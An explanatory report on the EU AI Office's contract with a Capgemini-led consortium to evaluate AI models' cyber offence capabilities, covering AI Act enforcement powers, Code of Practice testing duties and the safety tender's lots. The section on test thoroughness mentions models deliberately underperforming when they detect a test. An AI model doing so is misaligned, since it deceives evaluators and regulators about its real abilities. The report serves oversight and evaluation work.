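# The Capgemini-led EU consortium on AI safety and cyber risk

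## What the consortium is and the terms needed to follow its work

On 5 November 2026, the French consulting and technology company Capgemini announced that the European Commission's AI Office had chosen it to lead a consortium on AI safety and cyber risk. The consortium will assess how capable advanced AI models are of carrying out cyberattacks on their own or helping people do so. Capgemini's partners are Wavestone, a consulting firm, and the Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE), France's public laboratory for measurement and testing. According to Capgemini (2026), the group will model new cyberattack risks, develop tools for testing models and methods for checking compliance, and do technical assessments on request. The work supports the enforcement of the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force on 1 August 2024.

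### Who decides and who advises

National governments and the Commission share enforcement of the AI Act, and *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes this arrangement as a hybrid. But Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive enforcement powers over the companies that supply the large multi-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a reference site on the law.

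The Commission exercises these powers through the AI Office. The name suggests a separate agency, but the Office sits inside the Commission's department for digital policy, and under *Article 3*, as the European Commission publishes it, any mention of the AI Office in the Act counts as a mention of the Commission. It employs more than 125 people in six units, one of which handles AI safety, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office* page. Until August 2026 the Office could only ask companies to cooperate. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require changes, up to the withdrawal of the model from the market. The Commission can also impose fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, as Christoph (2026) explained in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

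A provider is whoever develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name, whether free or paid. OpenAI, Google and the French company Mistral AI are all providers. The rules apply wherever the provider is based, as the European Commission notes in its questions and answers on these models. Providers do most of the work the law requires, because they must find and reduce the risks of their own models.

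Outside contractors such as the Capgemini consortium, which won one of six parts of a larger tender, help the AI Office but have no decision-making power. In the European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, the enforcement tasks (monitoring providers, evaluating models, requesting corrective measures) belong to the AI Office and the Commission, and the contractors supply technical assistance. If the consortium found that a model could break into an ordinary firm's payroll system without human help, it would report this to the AI Office. Only the Commission could then fine the provider or require it to add safeguards.

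The contractors probably have more influence than that formal line suggests. The Commission wants them to help produce a risk model and thresholds. A risk model is a step-by-step account of how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm, and thresholds are the levels of ability or risk at which someone ought to act. Whoever drafts a threshold strongly influences the decisions based on it, and more so if the regulator has few specialists of its own. Christoph thinks the AI Office has too few staff for its task and that qualified outside evaluators are even scarcer.

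FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, leads a parallel consortium on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and its plans give an idea of the daily work. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes three years of workshops with the AI Office, adversarial testing of models and regular briefings for the Commission on new models and incidents. The work produces threat models, benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and assessments, none of which is a ruling on a company.

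Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, the European Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. The experts must meet criteria in the Act, and the Commission must adopt rules for selecting them. Capgemini announced a contract won by tender and mentioned no such appointment. The same people might in principle hold both roles, but winning the contract does not by itself make anyone an appointed expert.

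### Models and the risks they carry

A general-purpose AI model, or GPAI model, can do many different tasks competently, and other companies can build it into their own products. A familiar example is the model behind a chatbot, which may translate a letter for one user and correct a spreadsheet for another. A program that does only one task, such as reading number plates, is not a GPAI model, even if it does that task well.

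The Act distinguishes a model from an "AI system" built on it. If a travel agency rents a language model and turns it into a booking assistant, the assistant is the system. The distinction matters because the EU's formal procedure for checking AI products before sale applies to certain systems but not to models.

Some GPAI models carry systemic risk. The Act defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. A risk is systemic when it comes from abilities that only the most advanced models have, significantly affects the EU market (through the model's reach, or through harm to such things as public health or security), and can spread at scale through the products that use the model. A model that enables thousands of unskilled people to shut down hospital computers is closer to posing a systemic risk than a chatbot that gives a traveller the wrong train time.

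The Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as models improve. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, including its number of users and its access to tools.

This contract concerns cyber offence risk, the systemic risk that a model helps people to attack computer systems or attacks them by itself. The term comes from the tender, and Article 3 does not define it. Capgemini lists the activities involved as the automated discovery of vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use), the design of techniques to exploit them, and the coordination of large-scale attacks. The worry is that one person with a capable model could test a very large number of systems for weaknesses in a short time.

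Defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. The European Commission's *New EU plan to address the risks and opportunities of advanced AI* (2026) starts from a similar difficulty, that AI can improve security but also speed up attacks. For example, a firm can use a model to find and fix a hole in its own payroll software. A high score on a hacking test therefore does not settle whether a model is too dangerous to release, because much depends on who gets access, what the provider's safeguards prevent and how fast defenders repair their software.

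It is also easy to mix up cyber offence risk with the security of the model itself. If thieves copy a model from a provider's servers, that is a failure to protect the model. Cyber offence risk concerns what the model can do to other people's computers, whether the person using it is a thief or a paying customer. (The two can meet, of course: a thief may be able to strip out the safeguards.)

### Release and the Code of Practice

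The Act's term for release is "placing on the market". It means the first time a provider supplies a model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business, whether paid or free. If a company trains a model in January, uses it internally in February, launches it in the United States in March and opens it to European customers in April, it places the model on the EU market in April.

The definition of placing on the market has no minimum number of users, so a provider that gives a powerful model to even a few selected firms in the EU before anyone else would, on a plain reading, have placed it on the market. Under *Recital 97*, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, the definition of a GPAI model should not cover models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. The recital also has a general exception for a company's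 purely internal uses, but models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The line between research and internal use is not obvious, so a provider could use its strongest model internally for months without it being clear whether those obligations apply.

The Code of Practice is a voluntary document that sets out how providers can meet the Act's duties for GPAI models. Sorbonne Université's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* describes it as a practical tool. Following the code gives providers an easy way to show that they meet these duties, which are legally binding. Providers that don't follow it must still comply and find their own way to prove it.

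Signatories to the Code document each model on a standard form that covers matters such as computing power and energy use, keep it for at least ten years and give it to the AI Office on request, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Free open-source models are exempt if they pose no systemic risk. By May 2026 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the Code, and Meta was the most prominent company that had not. Christoph notes that the Commission has told non-signatories to expect more requests for information.

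### Test, evaluation, audit and approval

These four words differ in who does the work and in what happens after a bad result, though news reports often use them interchangeably. For example, a provider might be about to release a model that is good at finding flaws in software.

The provider's own engineers test the model. They might give it a hundred programs with known flaws and count how many it finds, then add the safeguards and see whether it still helps a user who asks for an attack. They know the model best and can start before anyone outside has seen it, but they work for a company that wants to sell it. EU law relies heavily on this kind of test. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate their models. The European Commission (2026) stated in a July press release that advanced models "must be evaluated" before they reach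 the EU market. That sentence does not specify who evaluates them, but Article 55 gives the duty to the provider.

An outside evaluation may use the same hundred programs, but someone independent of the provider runs them. It may also include red-teaming, in which evaluators play the attacker and try to get harmful help from the model, or an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model. The result is an estimate rather than a pass or fail, for instance that novices with the model broke into twice as many practice networks as novices without it.

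A provider may bring in an outside evaluator under the Code of Practice, but that evaluator then depends on the company for access and perhaps for its next contract. In June 2026 the AI Office was still gathering views on how independent and qualified such evaluators should be. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) distinguished them from the experts whom the Commission itself may appoint. Under Article 92, the AI Office can also evaluate a model after consulting the board of member-state representatives, and can request access to the source code. It can carry out such an evaluation only if the provider's information is not enough to judge compliance or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk.

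In a technical audit, as the term is used here, an outside auditor examines a model and its safeguards against a list of requirements and states whether the provider meets them. For example, one requirement might be that the safeguards block a given share of attempts to obtain a working attack. "Audit" is not among the 68 definitions in Article 3, so the word has no fixed meaning in this part of EU law.

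The consortium's task closest to auditing is designing "technical compliance methodologies". Auditing a model requires an agreed method and a threshold to measure it against, and the AI Office is paying for help with both. The Office could equally use the same methods for its own occasional evaluations.

Approval before sale differs from an audit because it lets an authority block a product before it is sold. For example, a manufacturer may not sell a new drug in the EU until it has an authorisation. The law might instead require a provider to obtain an audit and submit the result, but leave it free to release the model without waiting for approval.

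The closest thing to approval in the AI Act is conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a high-risk AI system, such as software that screens job applicants, meets the Act's requirements. It does not cover GPAI models. It is also weaker than the authorisation of a medicine, because in some cases the provider does the assessment itself. Capgemini mentions conformity assessment among the partners' skills, but the contract does not make the partners an approval body for AI models.

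### The question that ITPro raised

The technology news site ITPro covered the award on 10 November 2026 in *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* (Woollacott, 2026). According to the line beneath the headline, the programme could lead to mandatory technical audits of high-capability models before they are deployed in the EU. Capgemini's announcement contains no such prediction.

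The Act's closest terms for what ITPro seems to mean by "high-capability model" and "deployment" are "GPAI model with systemic risk" and "placing on the market". In those terms, the suggestion is that a provider would have to let an outsider examine such a model against stated requirements, and obtain a finding, before its first customer in the EU could use it. It is unclear what would happen after a bad finding. If the provider then had to wait for the Commission's consent, the audit would become a form of approval.

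A contract between the Commission and Capgemini cannot impose duties on OpenAI or Mistral AI. For ITPro's suggestion to come true, a change in the law or a stricter application of providers' existing duties would have to make the audits compulsory.

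## 2024 to 2025: what EU law requires before and after a model's release

A compulsory audit would have to build on duties in the AI Act of 2024 that providers of general-purpose models have had to meet only since 2 August 2025. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to meet them for models that were on the market before that date, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It mainly changed the rules for AI systems and did not change the articles on classifying models, evaluating them, restricting them and fining their providers (51, 92, 93 and 101).

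### Classification and notification

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is classed as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, as assessed with technical tools such as benchmarks. The Commission can designate other models on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that supports the AI Office.

Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act also uses a proxy. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. Ten thousand chips, each doing a thousand trillion operations a second without pause, would pass that mark in under twelve days. The European Commission has put the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros. (A much lower mark, 10^23 operations,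 helps to decide whether a model that generates language, images or video counts as general-purpose in the first place, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.)

Training computation is only a rough guide to hacking ability. A smaller model trained heavily on software flaws could be better at hacking than a larger, more general one. The smaller model would count as a systemic-risk model only if tests showed its capabilities were high enough or the Commission designated it.

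The threshold of 10^25 operations may also cover too many models. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet the systemic-risk duties. In a statement that accompanies the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise it, consider thresholds based on capability and give providers a quick way to contest the presumption. Article 51 obliges the Commission to adjust the threshold when the state of the art requires it, but the July 2026 text still set it at 10^25.

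The European Union's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will meet it. Companies plan their computing budgets before they start training, so this duty can arise months before there is a finished model to test. The provider can argue in its notification that its model does not belong in the class. The Commission can designate the model even if the provider does not notify it. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, but only after six months and with new evidence, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. After notifying the Commission, the provider does not have to wait for a set period or a reply before it releases the model.

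### What the Act requires of every provider

Providers of general-purpose models must prepare some documents whether or not their model poses systemic risk. Hogan Lovells' *The EU AI Act* (2024), a law firm's checklist, includes technical documentation, a policy on EU copyright law and a summary of the training content. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). It must assess and reduce the systemic risks that could come from developing, releasing or using the model. It must also track serious incidents, report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intruders.

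Article 55 doesn't mention outside evaluators or set a date by which the evaluation must be complete. In July 2026 the Commission stated that advanced models must be evaluated before they reach the EU market. That is a sensible reading, since a provider can hardly reduce the risks of a release that has already happened. But a provider could argue otherwise from Article 2(8), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026), under which the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model's release. That argument looks weak given that Article 55 names development as a source of risk and Article 52 requires notification while training may still be under way. Still, it leaves some doubt about how much testing the Act requires, and how early.

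Providers may rely on the Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, an official European technical standard that gives companies a presumption of compliance. According to *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a brief from the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, the standards bodies were expected to need up to three years. A provider that uses neither the Code nor a standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance" (artificialintelligenceact.eu), which the Commission then assesses. This assessment is the closest thing to official approval in Article 55, but the article does not require the provider to hold back its model until the assessment is finished.

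### What the Code of Practice adds

The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, most of the relevant providers have signed it. Meta remains the main exception. The Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk, is far more specific than Article 55.

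A signatory starts by writing a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how it will assess risks and decide whether they are acceptable. It must confirm the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release. It then sends the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. This is probably the first detailed document the Office sees from a company with a new model.

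#### Cyber offence and the provider's own thresholds

Cyber offence is one of four risks that every signatory must examine for every model in the class. The others are loss of human control over a model, large-scale manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The chapter defines cyber offence as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance on power grids or other critical systems. A model can add to this risk by making attacks much easier for unskilled people or by helping skilled people do much more damage. The definition's examples, which include automated discovery of vulnerabilities and the scaling of attacks, closely resemble the activities listed in Capgemini's announcement.

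For each of the four risks, the signatory must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. A low tier might cover finding known flaws in small programs, and a high one taking over a well-defended company network without help. The signatory must then estimate how likely and severe the harm would be, add a safety margin for errors in its tests, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the signatory must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

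The Code has a rule against releasing a model whose risks are unacceptable, but the company that wants to sell the model defines "unacceptable". The company has to justify its risk tiers to the AI Office, which can object to them. But the Office has no threshold of its own, so it has little to compare them with. The Capgemini consortium's work on thresholds could fill this gap.

The Code is also meant to limit the conflict of interest inside the company. To satisfy the rules on responsibility, a signatory can, among other measures, assign risk monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provides a checklist for dividing these roles. An executive outside the product team can still feel pressure to meet a launch date.

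#### How thorough the tests must be

A weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. A model given ten minutes and no tools may fail to break into a server that it could enter in a day with the right software. The chapter therefore requires signatories to draw out as much of the model's ability as the relevant attackers could. They must also guard against the model deliberately performing badly because it detects a test.

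Testers need suitable access, which can include a version of the model with few or no safeguards. They also need enough time, and the chapter describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. Signatories must also test the safeguards, including against attempts to get around them. This is important for cyber offence because a provider will often argue that its model can hack well but that its filters stop customers from using it to do so.

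#### When outsiders must evaluate the model

Appendix 3.5 of the chapter requires a signatory to have both its own staff and independent external evaluators test the model. The external evaluators must know the subject, have experience testing models and be able to protect sensitive information. "Independent" means not depending on the provider for money, operations or management. A testing firm that earned most of its income from one AI company would presumably not be independent of that company.

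One of the two situations in which a signatory can do without external evaluators is when its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for the risk in question. The provider must know the reference model well, and the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that add no material risk. The new model must also raise no materially different risk scenario. Any model released before the chapter's publication can serve as the reference if nothing suggests that its risks are unacceptable. Newer models qualify once they have passed the full assessment and the AI Office has received their report.

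A provider whose new model is much better at hacking than its predecessors can't use this exception for cyber offence. Torchio and Goodger expect the exception to matter less than it seems, because companies want each new model to differ from the last. They think external assessment may become the norm in practice.

The other exception applies when the provider has looked for qualified evaluators early enough and failed to appoint any. The chapter gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. The provider may then go ahead without them, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. If Christoph is right that qualified evaluators are scarce, providers could need this exception quite often, perhaps most often for the hardest tests.

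External evaluators cannot veto a release, but the provider must explain whether and how their findings influenced its decision, and pass on any available reports from them as far as confidentiality allows. If an evaluator concluded that a model was too dangerous to release, the provider could disagree, give its reasons and release it. The AI Office would then have a strong reason to step in.

#### The Model Report and the weeks around release

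The Safety and Security Model Report is the main document the AI Office receives about a particular model. In it, the provider describes the model, its test results and its safeguards, and explains in detail why it considers the risks acceptable. The provider must also state the conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. For each relevant evaluation, the report includes at least five random samples of test inputs and the model's outputs, so that officials can judge for themselves what a score means.

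The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the provider places the model on the market, so a provider could send it on the morning of the launch. The provider can send the full report up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it supplies an interim report without delay. The interim report must give the reasons for proceeding and any new information that changes the wider risk picture, but it need not include the full test results. The public could therefore be using a model for three weeks before the AI Office sees the detailed evidence on its hacking ability.

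Torchio and Goodger call this approach dangerous because regulators may learn about the risks of a new capability too late. They want a future version of the Code to make providers share interim reports before release. Their criticism of the fixed deadlines is fair, but the AI Office may know more than the deadlines suggest, since it already holds the Framework and has been talking to providers about their risk assessments since August 2025.

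After release, the signatory must monitor how people use the model and give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it, unless the model counts as similarly safe. The signatory may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. It must update the Model Report for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

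The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the chapter also sets deadlines for the first report. A provider has two days after it learns that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

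### What the AI Office can do

The European Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, but the AI Office's first choice is still "technical compliance dialogues", which are talks with a provider about its risk assessments. The Commission plans to use its formal powers where talks are not enough.

Monitoring under Article 89 is the mildest of these powers. The Office can check whether providers comply with the Act and whether signatories follow the Code. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains that companies that build products on someone else's model can also complain to the Commission about breaches of Articles 53 to 55. These companies may notice problems early because they use the model every day. Under Article 90, the scientific panel can warn the Office about a systemic risk, and under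 Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information.

#### Evaluating a model

Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model if the provider has given insufficient information or if there is a systemic risk to investigate. Before the evaluation, the Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about internal tests and safeguards. According to the European Commission, a request for access must include its legal basis, purpose and reasons, a deadline and the possible fines.

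The European Commission adopted the procedural rules for these evaluations, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), on 20 July 2026 and published them the next day. They entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the enforcement powers took effect.

Officials can demand much more access than a customer has, including access to the source code, the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and the infrastructure that hosts the model. The Commission can ask for everything the provider's own employees can access, and more. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. This is useful for a cyber evaluation because a provider that could see the test tasks might train its next model on them.

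The regulation gives the Commission three ways to appoint independent experts to do the work. It can choose them through an open call, from which it may also build a standing list. It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. It can also use a procurement procedure under the EU's financial rules, a route that could be open to a company such as Capgemini.

Before it appoints an expert, the Commission must take into account shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. The regulation does not make each of these ties an automatic bar to appointment. The provider under evaluation can object to the choice of expert.

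#### Requiring changes and imposing fines

The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists three kinds of measure that the Commission may request from a provider. The first is compliance with the provider's basic duties on documentation, copyright and representation. The second is action to reduce a systemic risk, which the Commission may request only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The third is restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. Although this is the most drastic measure, the article does not expressly require a prior evaluation for it, only that it be necessary and appropriate.

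If a provider in talks with the Commission offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. For example, a provider might promise to give only vetted security firms access to its model's hacking tools.

According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine a provider that ignores such a request, breaks the Act, gives incorrect information or refuses access for an evaluation. In each case the provider must have acted intentionally or negligently.

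Before it fines a provider, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and give the provider at least 21 days to reply in writing. It must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

In urgent cases, the July 2026 regulation lets the Commission act faster by ordering interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. These may include keeping a model off the market. The Commission must find, on an initial assessment, that the provider has infringed the Act, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. This looks like the Commission's clearest power to stop a release before it happens. Because the power appears in the procedural regulation and not in Article 93, a provider subject to such an order might well ask a court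 whether the Commission was entitled to create it.

### An example: a model with strong hacking ability

Suppose a company in California plans to release a model in the EU on 7 June 2027. It is the company's first model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and early tests suggest that the model can break into ordinary company networks with little help. On 1 February the company learns that the training run will pass the threshold, and it notifies the Commission two weeks later. The table shows the company's deadlines, ignoring public holidays.

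| Latest date | What the company must do | Who has this duty |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February | Notify the Commission of the model | Every provider |
| 15 March | Confirm its Safety and Security Framework, and give it to the AI Office within five business days | Code signatories |
| Before release | Appoint an EU representative and prepare the documentation, copyright policy and summary of training content | Every provider, though only non-EU companies need a representative |
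| Before release, on the Commission's reading | Evaluate the model, including adversarial testing, and reduce its cyber risk | Every provider with a model in the systemic-risk class |
| Before release | Complete the Code's full risk assessment, with external evaluators unless an exception applies, and find the risks acceptable | Code signatories |
| 7 June | Give the AI Office the Model Report, or an interim report followed by the full one by 28 June | Code signatories |

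The company must also secure the model against theft throughout, whether or not it has signed the Code.

If the company has signed, finding evaluators will probably be the tightest part of the schedule. A public call of 20 business days followed by 20 business days of testing takes eight weeks, so the call would have to open by 12 April for a release on 7 June. That leaves no time to negotiate contracts or fix anything the testers find. The company can't skip external testing by classing the model as "similarly safe", because the model is better at hacking than anything the company has released before. If no qualified evaluators respond to the call, the company can still release the model on 7 June, provided it finds the risk acceptable with the added uncertainty.

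A provider that hasn't signed the Code of Practice has no fixed duty to hire external evaluators or to send a Model Report. It must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission how it does so. Good external tests may be its most convincing evidence.

Suppose that in July a criminal group uses the model to shut down a regional hospital network. If the damage is serious and irreversible, a signatory of the Code must send its first report within two days of learning that its model was involved. A company that hasn't signed the Code must report without undue delay, which leaves the deadline more open to dispute.

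The AI Office could demand the test records and ask why the safeguards failed. If the answers were not good enough, it could evaluate the model itself, using a version without safeguards. The Commission could then request stronger filters, limit the model to vetted customers or have it withdrawn from the EU. It could also fine the company if it found that the company had negligently broken the Act. For a company with a worldwide turnover of 2 billion euros, the fine could reach 3 percent, or 60 million euros.

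These powers work best when customers use the model through the company's own servers, because the company can change the service or switch it off. If the company had published the weights, a recall would not remove copies that people had already downloaded, so what happens before 7 June would matter much more than anything the Office could do in July.

### Does release depend on an audit or approval?

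As of December 2026, neither the AI Act nor the Code makes the release of a general-purpose model conditional on an outside audit or official approval. A provider that has notified the Commission and met its other duties may release its model.

Appendix 3.5 of the Code comes closest to a compulsory audit. A signatory that cannot use either exception has promised to have outsiders test its model as part of the assessment it must finish before release. But the promise binds only companies that chose to sign, and the evaluators give the provider evidence rather than a pass or fail. Article 101 does not list breaking the Code as a ground for a fine in itself. To fine a signatory for skipping the external tests, the Commission would have to show a breach of the Act, most likely of Article 55. That should not be very hard if the company had no other good evidence that its model was safe.

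## April 2025 to February 2026: the tender for AI safety contractors

To show that a provider has breached Article 55, the Commission needs evidence that doesn't come only from that provider, and it decided to buy some of the expertise needed to obtain it. In April 2025, a few months before the duties for general-purpose models took effect, it announced a tender called "Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety" (EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032). According to the tender notice, the AI Office wanted contractors to help it carry out its tasks under Articles 89, 92 and 93, particularly assessing the risks that models pose.

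In spring 2025, Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament who helped to draft the AI Act, warned that a lack of money and talent would be one of the main obstacles to enforcing it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, reported his warning in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Zenner was speaking mainly about national authorities, which lose technical staff to better-paying technology companies. The AI Office presumably has to recruit from the same small pool.

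### Timetable, money and bidders

The date bidding opened is not entirely clear. On 2 May 2025, the regulatory news service MLex described the tender as open, in *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). In its newsletter from about the same time, the Future of Life Institute still expected it "soon". Werner (2025), in *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*, reported the launch on 17 July. The Commission probably announced the tender in the spring and began taking bids later. According to Werner, bids were due by 16:00 on 25 August 2025.

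The contracts were worth an estimated 9.08 million euros in total. According to Werner, the money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology. Most of the fund goes to areas such as supercomputers, chips, data sharing and digital skills, but the European Commission's *Digital Europe Work Programme 2025–2027* (2026) also lists enforcement of the AI Act among its aims. The fund has about 3.2 billion euros for those three years, so the tender equals less than 0.3 percent of it.

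Applicants for this funding must assess the security issues in their projects and explain how they will handle them. The Commission can review their answers and carry out further checks during a project. In some parts of the programme, it also restricts participation by foreign-controlled companies, because a foreign government could force them to hand over sensitive information. That concern would apply to a collection of unpublished hacking tests, but it is not clear which restrictions, if any, applied to this tender.

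A procurement adviser who writes as SamuelK tried to interest AI safety researchers in bidding. In *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, SamuelK (2025) complained that new AI tenders kept going to the same consultants, who knew the paperwork well but had little understanding of the risks. The post's rule of thumb was that an organisation with fewer than 15 people needed a partner, while one with more than 50 people and three years of history could bid alone. Every bidder needed at least one significant earlier project. SamuelK told a reader that organisations from countries without access could still take part as subcontractors, but this advice seems to have relied on an AI-generated summary of the tender documents.

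### The six lots

Organisations could bid for any of the six lots separately. The values in the table are the estimates that SamuelK published. They add up to the official total, but the prices in the signed contracts may differ.

| Lot | Subject | Estimated value | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks | €1.8 million | Consortium led by FAR.AI, announced February 2026 |
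| 2 | Cyber offence risks | €2 million | Consortium led by Capgemini, announced November 2026 |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1.8 million | Not known |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | Leader not known; FAR.AI is a subcontractor |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group and partners, announced February 2026 |
| 6 | Software interface for testing AI agents | €1.08 million | Not known |

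Cyber offence is the largest lot, with 22 percent of the money. If the cyber contract lasts three years, as the CBRN contract does, it is worth about 670,000 euros a year, which might pay for a handful of specialists and some computing time. With that budget, the contractors can build tests and run a few large studies, but they could hardly examine every new model in depth.

The first four lots cover the four risks that every signatory of the Code of Practice must examine. The fifth covers harms that build up as large numbers of people use a model, such as discrimination, threats to free speech and damage to health. The Commission is paying for risk models and tests for these harms even though they are not on the Code's fixed list.

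Lot 6 is for shared equipment. An AI agent is a model that acts through software, for instance by browsing the web or typing commands into an operating system. Testing an agent requires a controlled environment where it can act without harming real systems. The contractor must supply the software, support with cloud computing and a method for running many benchmarks. The European Commission has cited this lot as an example of how the AI Office is following the development of agents, while describing its regulatory thinking about them as preliminary.

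Lot 6 could matter a great deal for the cyber contract. Asking a model questions about hacking shows what it knows, but to find out whether it can break into a network, a tester has to give it one to attack. The cyber contractors would presumably want to run these attacks on the lot 6 interface. If the interface is late, they will have to build their own or use existing tools.

### What the contractors have to do

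The five risk lots have six tasks in common, although the amount of work on each varies from lot to lot.

The work starts with workshops in which the contractors and the AI Office produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds. In the cyber lot, one scenario might involve a criminal with little training using a model to take over a water company's pumps. The participants would break the attack into steps, such as getting into the office network, taking over an administrator's account and reaching the control system. They would then ask which steps stop untrained people today, and how much help from a model would change that. A threshold might be that the model gets from the office network to the control system without human help in half of its attempts.

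The scenarios determine what the contractors need to test. Some suitable tests already exist, and one task is to fit publicly available ones into the risk framework. For a published hacking benchmark, for example, the contractors have to work out which step of the attack on the water company it measures, if any. In the CBRN lot, SecureBio, a research organisation that works on biological threats, plans to bring in established tests such as its own Virology Capabilities Test (SecureBio, 2026). Using existing tests saves money and lets officials compare their results with those that providers have published.

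The contractors develop new tests, private to the Commission, where no good test exists. SecureBio intends to write tests for biological threat scenarios that current tests cover poorly, and to have human experts take tests too. A model's score is hard to interpret without experts' scores for comparison. A score of 45 percent is impressive if specialists score 40 percent, but much less so if they score 90 percent.

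The contractors must also write a reference procedure and a reporting template for assessing risk with these tests. Results depend so much on the testing conditions that two competent teams could test the same model and reach opposite conclusions. A fixed procedure makes results comparable between companies and over time. It would also help the Commission in a dispute, since a provider could otherwise object that its model was tested under harder conditions than a competitor's.

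Some evaluations are too expensive to run on every model, so the AI Office can order them as needed. These include red-teaming and uplift studies, which may need many human participants. Some evaluations give better insight into a risk but take more time, data or computing power, or need access to sensitive systems, according to the European Commission's summary of a paper by researchers at the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. With only 2 million euros for cyber offence, the Office will probably reserve the most demanding studies for models that have already done worryingly well on cheaper tests.

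Finally, the contractors regularly brief the AI Office on new models, sources of risk, safeguards and incidents, in addition to the Office's own monitoring. The briefings also cover elicitation techniques, which are ways of getting a model to show its full ability. A new technique can make an old test result obsolete even if the provider has changed nothing. For example, if someone publishes a tool that lets an existing model keep working on an attack for hours, the model may complete steps it used to fail.

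#### Audits and compliance

In an article on the site of BABL AI, which sells AI audits, Werner writes that each risk lot includes "technical support for AI audits". The Commission's description of the tasks does not mention audits, and the list above includes nothing a provider would have to pass before releasing a model.

Capgemini's contract includes "technical compliance methodologies", its closest task to auditing, and Technopolis Group, which won the sociotechnical lot, is to design a "technical compliance toolkit". The notice's summary lists no task by either name. The similar wording from winners of different lots suggests that the detailed specifications included a separate compliance task, though both companies may be describing the reference procedure in grander terms.

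### Why a regulator would keep its tests private

The Commission did not explain in the notice why the new tests should be private. One likely reason is that tests published online, along with their solutions, can unintentionally end up in the large amounts of internet text that providers use to train their models. A model may then reproduce a solution it has seen, which would lead testers to overestimate its ability.

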